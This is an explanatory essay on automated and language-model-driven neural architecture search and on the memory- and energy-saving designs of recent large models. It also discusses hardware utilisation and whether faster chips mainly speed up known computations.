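Going from 100 to 1,000 trials adds less than 0.2 points, not much more than the effect of different starting weights. The bell curve may even overestimate the best scores, because the best of the 214 real networks scored only 97.56%. If chips become 30% more energy-efficient each year, a developer has to wait almost nine years to run ten times as many trials on the same electricity.

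Random search does much worse in large spaces where good designs are rare, and a better search strategy can help more there. Changing the space can help even more. People have usually had to design the spaces, so several research groups have recently tried using language models to do it.

### Language models as designers

A language model can write the code for a new network directly, so nobody has to list the allowed designs beforehand. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much of the work a language model should do. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases:

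1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes networks, sees their scores and tries again, for up to 160 attempts.
2. It divides the best network into parts and writes up to eight alternatives for each part, which creates a new search space.
3. An ordinary evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these parts.

AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, which included classifying images, recognising hand gestures from muscle signals and predicting the results of chess games. The language model's own designs from the first phase were enough to do this on 10 tasks. The whole process cost an average of $58 per task, including $13 for the language model.

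Those headline results come from one run per task. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, and the averages are less impressive. The table shows the test errors for five of the six.

| Task | Best published result | Language model alone | With evolutionary search added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 48.2% | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Tiled images | 7.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
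| Chess results | 31.2% | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| Hand gestures | 6.4% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Languages | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Evolutionary search made a statistically significant difference on the first three tasks, but AgentNAS clearly beat the published result on only the first of these. AgentNAS also won on the sixth task, which uses a different error measure. On the spherical images, evolutionary search produced a drop of 6.4 points in the single run in the main results, but an average drop of 2.2 points over ten runs.

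Jeong and colleagues also tested whether better training explained the gains. They kept the language model's first network and let the model make 160 attempts at improving only the training recipe. On the tiled images, the error was 57%, compared with 11% when the model could also change the architecture. Architecture changes gave the larger gain on five of the six tasks. They also retrained the final networks with the recipe of einspace, a rival search method, and the networks still beat einspace on four of the six tasks.

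The search space again mattered more than the strategy. In the language model's space for tiled images, random search reduced the error to 11% in 160 trials. In einspace's much broader space, it reduced the error only to 69% in 1,000 trials. Weaker language models sometimes failed to build a usable space. Every network had to train within an hour on an 11 GB GPU, and more than a third of the successful test runs came close to the time limit, so the results are weak evidence about large networks.

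### The pull of familiar designs

Language models tend to propose designs that resemble those in their training data. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to counter this by giving the model less freedom. Its system, LLMasTool, collects more than 1,400 building blocks from existing code and represents each network as a tree of blocks. An ordinary algorithm chooses the kind of change and where to make it, and the language model fills in the details.

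Yoshimura and colleagues started from a small network for phones that scored 24.2% on a set of images in 100 categories. They tested 100 new designs with each version of the system and trained each network for only one pass through the data.

| How the system changed the network | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model writes new code freely | 28.6% |
| Language model chooses all the changes to the tree | 33.4% |
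| Algorithm also sets the direction, and the model's role is sometimes minimal | 36.2% |
| System can also repeat kinds of change that worked | 38.9% |
| System also favours changes with a good record | 40.8% |

Each step that moved decisions away from the language model helped. However, the model was Qwen3-8B, a small one from 2025, and a stronger model might propose more varied designs. Longer training might also change the ranking.

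Searching outside the usual hand-designed space also helped. On a standard test with CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, the best network in that space has an accuracy of 73.5%. LLMasTool started from a network that scored 70.9% and reached 77.8% after 500 trials, within the same limits on weights and FLOP. That is more than twice the improvement a perfect search of the hand-designed space could have achieved.

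Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, retrained a language model on its own best designs over 22 rounds. The average accuracy of its networks after one training pass through CIFAR-10 rose from 28% to 49%. On average, only half of the programs it wrote worked. Khalid and colleagues do not claim that any of its networks beat hand-designed ones after full training.

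The best score can also rise just because a search generates more candidates. *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends counting every candidate, including programs that crash, because reporting only the winner does not show whether a method would keep improving with a larger budget.

### Separating architecture from tuning

Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran 3,106 experiments to measure how much architecture changes add to ordinary tuning. A language-model agent based on GPT-5.4 could edit the training code of a small transformer, train the model for five minutes and keep the change if the score improved. The agent made about 100 attempts in each run.

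Wijaya compared four conditions: the agent could change anything, the agent could change only training settings such as the learning rate, architectures were drawn at random, or the original model was left unchanged. The table gives the scores in bits per byte, where lower is better, for English text and for SMILES, a notation for representing molecules as strings of characters.

| Condition | English text | SMILES |
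|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.153 | 0.596 |
| Agent changes only training settings | 1.147 | 0.581 |
| Agent changes anything | 1.123 | 0.586 |

On English, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the improvement. On SMILES, the agent did better when it could not change the architecture, probably because the original design already suited such simple data and trying to change it used up part of the budget. On proteins, the differences were too small to interpret.

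The total improvement on English is only 2.6%, and Wijaya found no statistically significant difference in search efficiency there between the agent and random architectures. The most useful changes, such as letting attention heads share stored data, were already well known. All 41 changes the agent discovered worked almost as well on the other kinds of data, which suggests that it was rediscovering generally good ideas rather than designing for molecules.

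### A ten-week run

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve an unusual image-recognition transformer. Its attention compares features of an image instead of places in it, so the standard recipes did not apply. The agent ran about 100 experiments one after another, keeping only the changes that helped.

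Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, but 79.5% of that gain came from the agent's first successful change, which added a feed-forward block. Ordinary transformers have had this block since 2017. The agent later got stuck, and only 6 of 29 consecutive ideas helped. Progress resumed after the researchers gave it access to published papers and let it change the code more freely.

The gains shrank on larger problems. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the agent tried 18 ideas and improved accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The more accurate network had 20% more weights, so it may not be more efficient. Three training choices that had worked for CIFAR-10 were also wrong for CIFAR-100 with a larger network.

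Safdar and Saadeldin blame the agent's caution mostly on the rule that it had to keep or discard each change immediately, which rewards small, safe steps. They did not compare it with a second agent or a run under a different rule, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The agent sometimes wrote that it should try something fundamentally different, then proposed another small variation.

### Searching for faster language models

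*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of small language models from NVIDIA and a way to make architecture search practical for language models. The team started from an already trained model and froze the weights in its feed-forward blocks, so they needed to retrain only the attention blocks to test a new design.

The procedure first worked out which layers needed full attention, then compared several kinds of linear attention for the rest. Linear attention replaces the stored data on every earlier token with a fixed-size summary, so the chip has less to read. The researchers then designed a new attention block themselves. Finally, the program adjusted details such as the number of heads, using speed measured on the hardware.

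The version of Jet-Nemotron with 2 billion weights matched or beat models of similar size such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, while producing text up to 53.8 times faster and reading prompts up to 6.1 times faster. The speedup in producing text should be much lower for short conversations, where full attention has little stored data to read. The gain comes mostly from moving less data, so it raises the FLOP per joule that a chip achieves. The search also depended on a conventional transformer that had already been trained.

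*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) also searched for small models that mix attention with other kinds of layer. When the goal was the best performance with a limited number of weights, the search found a model that scored at least 1.21% higher on commonsense reasoning than every competitor with 500 million weights.

### Searching for better code and circuits

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to improve many kinds of programs. A person provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system picks earlier programs from a database and asks language models to change them. It runs and scores the new versions, then adds the best to the database. It also keeps some variety there so that one early success does not dominate the search.

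AlphaEvolve found new ways to multiply matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. Its method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method and 49 for the previous best, from 1969. That is only 2% fewer than the 1969 method, and methods like these need extra additions and data movement, so AI chips gain little from them.

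AlphaEvolve's improvements to AI systems are its more useful results. According to Google DeepMind, it made an important kernel (a small program that does a basic operation on the chip) 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That implies the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster and removed unnecessary bits from a matrix-multiplication circuit for a future TPU.

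*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several successors, including K-Search and KernelFoundry, which look for faster GPU kernels. Kernels suit automated search because a computer can check within minutes whether one gives the right answer and how long it takes, whereas testing whether a new architecture improves a large language model can take weeks of training on thousands of chips.

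### Does search work for large models?

It is not publicly known whether any widely used large model of 2026 uses an architecture found by automated search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their leading models. The language models with searched architectures described above have at most a few billion weights.

Some small parts of large models are connected to search. In 2017, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le used an automated search to find the Swish activation function, which other researchers had already proposed. Many large language models now use SwiGLU, which combines Swish with a gate. SwiGLU saved little computation in small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

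The best evidence that a searched design can help at larger scale comes from *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), which used an evolutionary search to modify a small transformer and then trained larger versions of the result. With 500 million weights, the new design needed about a quarter of the training computation of a standard transformer. With 1.9 billion weights, it matched a transformer on a different test using about a third of the computation. Two simple changes produced most of the gain, which grew with the amount of computation.

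Most searches never reach a test like this, and success in a small test is weak evidence about a large model. Wijaya trained 20 designs for five minutes and again for two hours, and the rank correlation between the results was only 0.54 (1 would mean the same order both times). Even two hours is far less than the time it takes to train a large model.

Larger tests would be more reliable but would take a lot of computation. If a developer tested 100 candidates, each with 1% of the computation planned for the final model, the search would use as much computation as the final training run. A design that halved the computation needed for training would save only half that amount on the first model. To make up for the search, the developer would need to train at least two models of that size with the design, or save enough computation when running the model for users.

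## How deployed models are built around memory and energy

Companies published the designs of many large open models in 2025 and 2026. People designed most of these models by hand, and many of their changes reduce the data a chip has to read for each token. Some models use only a small part of their weights at a time, some store a shorter version of the context, and some replace most of their attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. The published settings are detailed enough to calculate how much each change saves.

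### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores many sub-networks, called experts, for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In each layer of V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the router picks six of 384 experts for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, or 3%, for any one token.

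At 2 FLOP per weight, each token takes about 98 billion FLOP, compared with 3.2 trillion if it used every weight. For a single user, the number of bytes read falls by the same factor. DeepSeek stores the experts in FP4, so the whole model is roughly 800 gigabytes, and each token requires reading about 25 gigabytes.

The saving in bytes shrinks when many users share the chips, because their tokens go to different experts. The table is based on tokens going to experts at random.

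| Tokens processed together | Experts in use | Weights read per token | FLOP per byte | FLOP per byte in an ordinary 49-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25 GB | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 64% | 7.9 GB | 12 | 260 |
| 256 | 98% | 3.0 GB | 33 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0.19 GB | 510 | 16,000 |

An H100 needs about 300 FLOP per byte read from memory to keep its FP16 units busy. An ordinary model with 49 billion weights would reach that ratio by processing fewer than 100 tokens at a time, but V4-Pro needs to process more than 2,000.

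Operators collect that many tokens by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds a few experts and receives the tokens meant for them from all the other chips. The connections between chips can then become the bottleneck. DeepSeek calculates that processing a token in an expert takes 6,144 FLOP for every byte sent over the network. A chip like NVIDIA's B200, which does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second, therefore needs a connection of about 730 gigabytes per second, and a faster one would add little.

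Even with a fast enough connection, the chip wastes time if it finishes sending tokens before it starts computing. DeepSeek's program splits the experts into small groups and computes one group while the tokens for the next are arriving. On the same chips, it ran 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than a strong version without this overlap.

Mixture-of-experts models also need a lot of memory, since all their weights have to be stored. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) puts high-bandwidth memory at about $30 per gigabyte and ordinary server memory (DDR5) at about $3. At those prices, storing V4-Pro costs about $24,000 in high-bandwidth memory and $2,400 in DDR5. DDR5 is slower, but large mixture-of-experts models need only about 1 terabyte per second of memory bandwidth to give one user 20 tokens per second, and servers with several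 CPUs can supply roughly that.

Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to train. DeepSeek's training loss repeatedly jumped, always alongside extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Its engineers limited those values and, after a jump, temporarily used a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts. The second remedy slowed training by about 20% while in use.

The results suggest that a model can do well with few active weights. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, compared with 37 billion for the earlier V3.2, yet before post-training V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 tests. It scored 7 points lower on one coding test and 3 points lower on a mathematics test. The total number of weights seems to matter more for factual knowledge. On a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights in total, scored 30%, and the larger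 V4-Pro scored 55%.

### Compressed and sparse attention

Attention stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. To write the next token, the model compares the current one with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values. With a long context, reading the stored keys and values can take far longer than reading the weights.

DeepSeek's baseline is a common design in which each layer keeps eight keys and eight values per token, each made of 128 16-bit numbers. That is 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token per layer. V4-Pro has 61 layers, so with this design a context of a million tokens would take 250 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold.

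V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that store much less:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. A small network called the indexer scores all the entries, and attention reads only the best 1,024.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them.

Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most. Each entry takes 576 bytes, and the sparse layers add a 64-byte key for the indexer. The sparse layers therefore need (576 + 64) ÷ 4 = 160 bytes per token, and the other layers need 576 ÷ 128 = 4.5 bytes. The average, 82 bytes, is 2% of the baseline, which matches DeepSeek's own figure.

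The next table uses the same settings to show the work needed to generate one token after a million others. The energy figures are rough because they rely on measurements that Karfakis and colleagues made on the A100.

| Attention in V4-Pro's 61 layers | Common design | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stored context | 250 GB | 5 GB |
| Data read for each new token | 250 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Arithmetic for each new token | 1.7 trillion FLOP | 0.2 trillion FLOP |
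| FLOP per byte | 7 | 300 |
| Energy for each new token | 27 J | 0.2 J |

The arithmetic falls about ninefold and the bytes read fall about 400-fold. V4-Pro's 128 attention heads share the same stored entries, so it does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it reads. Its 300 FLOP per byte is close to what an H100 needs to keep its FP16 arithmetic units busy.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP and 10% of the stored context that V3.2 needs, although V3.2 already had sparse attention. These are calculations, not measured speeds. The advantage is much smaller for short conversations, where there is little context to read.

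The indexer accounts for about 16 of the 17 megabytes that a sparse layer reads per token, because it still scores every entry. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the same trade-off in V3.2, where the indexer's work grows with the length of the context and only the indexer's small size limits the compute it needs. *LeanSparse* (2026), which studies how to run V4-Flash, keeps the indexer's keys on the GPU and moves the rest of the sparse layers' store to the host computer's cheaper memory. By the byte counts above, that would be about 90% of the store.

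Managing several kinds of stored data is more complicated. Many requests begin with the same text, so DeepSeek saves the compressed entries for that text on disk to avoid processing it again. Also saving the uncompressed recent tokens would take about eight times as much space. If DeepSeek saves none of them, V4-Pro has to reprocess the last 128 × 61 ≈ 7,800 tokens each time.

Reading only part of the context does not seem to hurt quality much. SK Telecom reports in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) that each token in its 688-billion-weight model reads only 2,048 earlier positions and that quality on long texts did not change. DeepSeek and SK Telecom both trained their models to work with sparse attention, so the result may not apply to a model that switches to it after training.

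### Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers

Recurrent layers go further and keep no record of individual tokens. Each attention head is replaced by a table of numbers S, the state, which the layer updates after every token. In simplified form, with k, v and q as lists of numbers computed from the current token:

new S = α × old S + k × v

output = q × new S

The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes older information fade. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so it can't hold everything. As a result, purely recurrent models are poor at copying or recalling exact passages, and developers therefore keep some attention layers. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 among the leading open models that now combine recurrent and attention layers, and gives a ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer for Qwen3.5 and Kimi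 K3.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares state sizes for a model with 7 billion weights. With 32,000 tokens of context, an attention layer with shared heads stores 128 mebibytes (a mebibyte is about a million bytes), while a recurrent layer stores 1.05. With the paper's settings, generating one token takes about 540 million FLOP in the attention layer and 4 million in the recurrent one. But one layer in every four still uses attention, so four layers store about 131 mebibytes instead of 512. This design can't reduce storage more than fourfold unless the remaining attention layers also shrink.

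Merrill and colleagues also ran the most nearly controlled test at this scale. They started with Olmo 3, an existing transformer in which three quarters of the layers read only the last 4,096 tokens. They replaced those layers with recurrent ones and kept the size and training recipe almost the same. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2 times.

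After the main training run, the hybrid was slightly worse at writing code and answering open questions, but it caught up after further training. On a test of finding information in 64,000 tokens of text, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid scored 76.9 when it used Olmo 3's method of handling word positions, so more than half of the difference came from its new method.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) uses the same idea in a much larger model. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, it has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. Each attention layer stores about 512 numbers per token, so at 16 bits a million tokens take up about 25 gigabytes, compared with 95 if all 93 layers used attention. The recurrent layers' states add only about 0.2 gigabytes. Moonshot claims that the design lets the model generate text up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens,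 which is more than the fourfold saving in storage. Fitting more conversations on each chip may explain some of the difference. Moonshot still recommends at least 64 chips for K3.

### How much faster hybrids run

NVIDIA has published the most speed tests of hybrids, using its own Nemotron models, which combine attention with Mamba-2 (a kind of recurrent layer) and mixture of experts. The results are in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

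| Nemotron model | Compared with | Tokens per second | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nano | GPT-OSS-20B | 2.2 times more | 8,000 tokens in, 16,000 out |
| 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 times more | 8,000 tokens in, 16,000 out |
| 3 Super | GPT-OSS-120B | up to 2.2 times more | 8,000 tokens in, 64,000 out |
| 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B (also a hybrid) | up to 7.5 times more | 8,000 tokens in, 64,000 out |
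| 3.5 Super | Qwen3.5-122B (also a hybrid) | 2.34 times more | 20-turn conversations |
| 3.5 Super | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next (also a hybrid) | 1.90 times more | 20-turn conversations |

The second row is probably the fairest comparison of a hybrid with a transformer, because both models have 30 billion weights and use 3 billion per token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) predicts that the gap will grow as texts get longer.

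The fourth and fifth rows compare nearly the same two designs, since NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Super from Nemotron 3 Super, but the advantage fell from 7.5-fold to 2.34-fold. The second test used different conversations and newer software, and NVIDIA counted only settings that gave each user at least 50 tokens per second. A speedup measured in one test is therefore weak evidence of the speedup in other uses.

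NVIDIA attributes Nemotron 3.5 Super's lead over the Qwen hybrids partly to its having fewer attention layers, storing less for each token and sending shorter lists of numbers between chips. The model is also better at speculative decoding, in which a small extra network guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks all the guesses at once.

Speculative decoding is harder with recurrent layers, though, because the number of correct guesses isn't known in advance, so the model has to save a copy of its state after each guess. Reusing the processing of earlier text is also harder. A saved Mamba-2 state takes up as much space as the attention data for about 4,000 tokens, so NVIDIA saves states only at widely spaced points. Without an extra copy near the end of the shared text, the model may have to reprocess thousands of tokens to continue from there.

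### Architecture, data and scale change together

Only the Olmo comparison comes close to isolating the effect of architecture. V4 differs from V3.2 in its attention, the connections between its layers, its training data and the method for adjusting its weights. DeepSeek credits V4-Flash's higher scores to architecture, data and training together, and its results don't show how much each contributed.

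Moonshot says training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that this figure combines the effects of new attention, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes. Moonshot credits the new connections alone with a gain of about 25%. If the gains multiply, which they often don't, the other changes together would account for a twofold gain.

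Released models are also a biased sample, because companies rarely publish their failed designs. Companies choose which rivals to test against, too. Byte and FLOP counts are more reliable than quality comparisons because they can be calculated directly from the published settings, but they don't show how much accuracy a design loses.

### How much of a chip's speed models use

Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels at the cloud company Together AI and teaches at the University of California, San Diego, argued in December 2025 that existing chips can still do much more, in reply to Dettmers's essay on the end of GPU progress. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often less than 10%. If so, better software and model designs could make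 the same chips several times faster. Fu's employer sells this kind of improvement, so the figures need checking.

DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so at 6 FLOP per weight per token the training took:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

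In that time the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FP16 operations, or twice as many in FP8. They therefore ran at about 35% of their FP16 peak, or 17% of their FP8 peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, so Fu's 20% is about right. ZeroEntropy's *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU)*, an undated guide for engineers, suggests 25% to 40% as a realistic target for training mixture-of-experts models. Some of the gap between that range and Fu's figure may come from dividing by different peaks.

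The same check works for inference with Nemotron 3.5 Super, which uses 12 billion weights per token. NVIDIA got up to 4,856 output tokens per second from one Blackwell GPU. The model also processed two new input tokens for each token it generated, so the chip did about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is 4% of the B200's peak in FP4, the format the model mostly uses, and 8% of its FP8 peak. The true figure is somewhat higher because this count leaves out attention and the rejected tokens in speculative decoding.

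Some of the gap between peak and actual speed can't be closed, because memory usually limits how fast a chip writes tokens. In *Model FLOPs utilization*, SemiAnalysis considers the share of memory bandwidth in use a better measure for writing tokens. Peak speed also counts only the tensor cores, which wait while slower parts of the chip apply activation functions. DeepSeek wants to replace SwiGLU with a simpler activation function for this reason.

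Chips also lose time starting each task, or kernel. DeepSeek's engineers cut this delay from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one by moving the checks before each start out of Python. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* adds that memory bandwidth has grown two- or threefold with each generation of GPU, but the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved. Removing one limit can expose another. When DeepSeek's program kept arithmetic, memory and network busy at the same time, the chips slowed down to stay within their power limits.

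Software has produced large gains on existing hardware. SemiAnalysis recorded a 110-fold increase in the speed of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one AMD chip in 26 days. An increase that large mostly shows how badly the first version ran. DeepSeek's gain of 1.5 to 1.73 times over software that was already good is a better guide to how much more software can improve speed.

Raising training utilisation from 20% to 50% would let the same chips do 2.5 times as much work. That equals about three and a half years of energy-efficiency improvement at 30% a year, but developers could get it only once. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu also argued that current models lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older, smaller clusters, while Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data. Both can be right, because a chip waiting for memory has spare arithmetic speed that better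 kernels alone can't use.

### The hardware lottery

A design can succeed because it suits the available chips, an effect Hooker (2020) named the "hardware lottery". Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors multiplied matrices too slowly to train networks with many layers. Progress came after researchers began using GPUs, which manufacturers had designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

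Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. When she wrote, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers optimised for models that already had customers. She describes researchers who struggled to train capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, on chips built for standard designs.

An architecture search that measures speed on existing chips has the same bias. Suppose a new design needs half the FLOP of a transformer but reads memory so irregularly that a GPU runs it three times slower than the transformer. The search will reject it, even if a different chip could run it twice as fast.

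Recurrent networks have returned in a form that GPUs can run well, which supports Hooker's argument. Merrill and colleagues note that newer recurrent layers, unlike the LSTM, use linear updates, which a chip can compute in parallel during training. NVIDIA has since adapted these layers further with ReplaySSM, which keeps a short list of recent changes and updates the stored state only occasionally. It does more arithmetic than the direct method but moves less data and shifts work to the tensor cores. In NVIDIA's tests, it raised total output by about 5% to 6%.

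Mixture of experts and sparse attention became common even though both read memory less regularly than ordinary transformers. Developers made them fast by writing new kernels for existing GPUs. This suggests that a large enough saving can overcome a poor fit with the hardware, at least for companies that can afford the engineering. It doesn't show what happened to ideas from researchers who couldn't afford it, and Hooker acknowledges that nobody can observe how a failed idea would have done on different chips.

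Some chip designers are specialising further. *NOVA* (2026) proposes hardware that computes close to the memory, for models that combine attention, state-space layers (the family that includes Mamba) and mixture of experts. Etched, an American start-up, announced a chip called Sohu in 2024 that runs only transformers. Such a chip can devote nearly all its area to one kind of model, but it loses much of its value if developers change the architecture. DeepSeek changed its attention design between V3.2 in 2025 and V4 in 2026, in less time than Hooker estimates it takes to develop a chip.

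## Does faster hardware only speed up known computations?

A slower chip can solve any problem that a faster one can, given enough memory and time. Some writers conclude that better hardware only produces known answers sooner, and that real advances must come from better methods. If they are right, slower progress in chips would matter much less for AI.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

For many hard problems, even an enormous speed-up barely increases the size of the problem a computer can handle. The table assumes a computer that can handle 50 items in a fixed time. The last column shows how many items it could handle in the same time if it were 1,000 times faster.

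| Running time grows as | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Reading a list | 50 | 50,000 |
| n² | Comparing every pair of items | 50 | 1,580 |
| n³ | Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way | 50 | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices | 50 | 60 |

In the last row, each extra item doubles the work. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, a thousandfold speed-up pays for only ten more items.

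Robert J. Marks applies this argument to AI in Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*. He imagines a computer that takes a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. Doubling its speed raises that to 100,001 bits, and 40 doublings, which make it a trillion times faster, raise it to only 100,040. He considers training neural networks this kind of search, so he expects faster computers to help only marginally.

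The arithmetic is correct, but no computer could do the search he starts from. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second could try every combination of about 84 bits in a year. Making it a trillion times faster would raise that to 124 bits, which is a small gain for such a large speedup but still almost 50% more.

Training a neural network also avoids trying every combination of weights, because the program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights together. This takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a developer with 1,000 times as much computation can use 32 times as many weights and 32 times as much text. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a modern transformer, that would cut the loss above the floor by 47%. This is a far greater improvement than in the last row of the table, but halving the loss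 above the floor still takes about 1,700 times as much computation.

### Speed and the discovery of methods

In practice, people don't run computations that take too long. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 55 days on 2,000 chips. NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, is 52 times slower in FP16, so 2,000 of them would have needed almost eight years, even if the model had fitted in their memory. A team comparing designs at that scale would finish one training run on P100s in the time it takes to finish about 50 on the newer chips.

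Researchers rarely know in advance which method will work, so they have to run experiments. Faster hardware makes more experiments practical, so it helps them discover new methods as well as run old ones.

The usual example of hardware enabling new results is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has often argued in talks that hardware enabled deep learning. Most of the algorithms existed by the late 1980s and large sets of labelled images arrived in the 2000s, but the field took off only when GPUs made training practical. Dally's employer sells GPUs and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but Hooker's history of neural networks supports the same order of events. Dettmers writes that AlexNet was possible only because its developers wrote one of the first programs that could run convolution, the network's main operation, across several GPUs.

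Nobody knew how accurate a network as large as AlexNet would be until somebody trained it, even though it could be called a known computation because researchers had used similar networks for years. Slower computers would have delayed the result, which persuaded much of the field to change direction.

Later progress suggests that a lack of good methods was also holding researchers back. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, according to Hernandez and Brown. At the pace of Moore's law, a 44-fold gain in computing power takes about 11 years. So with the methods of 2019, researchers could have matched AlexNet's accuracy in about 2001, if they had also had the labelled photographs.

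However, researchers found those methods using much faster chips, and the best network in that comparison came partly from an automated search. Its design would have run on old hardware, but people might never have found it using that hardware, and there is no way to test this.

The benefit of faster hardware for discovery also depends on where researchers look. In a well-designed search space, running ten times more random trials adds less than 0.2 points of accuracy. Extra speed helps much more when a method's advantage appears only in large runs, as it did when transformers replaced LSTMs.

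### How far better software can go

Marks recognises that better algorithms also make AI faster, but he credits them to human creativity, which he thinks no computer can have. AlphaEvolve's new methods for multiplying matrices are evidence that better algorithms don't have to come from human creativity, because a program proposed and tested these methods.

Leiserson and colleagues expect software, algorithms and specialised hardware to replace Moore's law as the main source of faster computing. The software gains come from removing waste. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of programmers who adapt existing code for a new purpose instead of writing tailored code. If each layer of adapted code is 80% as efficient as custom code, 20 layers leave 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the original efficiency.

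The waste can be even greater. In a teaching example from UC Riverside, a simple Python program takes 21,042 seconds, almost six hours, to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The calculation needs 137 billion FLOP, and the processor's peak speed is 836 billion FLOP per second, so a program running at peak speed would take 0.16 seconds. Better software could in principle do the calculation about 128,000 times faster on the same hardware.

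AI developers can't expect anything like that, because neural networks already run on carefully tuned kernels. If Fu is right that large training runs use about 20% of their chips' peak speed, perfect software would make them at most five times faster. AI has also already gained much of the speedup from specialised hardware, since GPUs are one example. Tao Schardl, one of Leiserson's co-authors, says such hardware can run programs tens to hundreds of times faster.

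Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, but they have limits too. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices replaces 8 multiplications with 7 each time it splits the matrices in half. Splitting 4,096 × 4,096 matrices down to single numbers takes 12 steps and reduces the multiplications by a factor of (8/7)¹² ≈ 5, before counting the extra additions. Any exact method has to read the 34 million numbers in the two matrices. The ordinary method does 69 billion multiplications, so no exact method could reduce the work much more than 2,000-fold.

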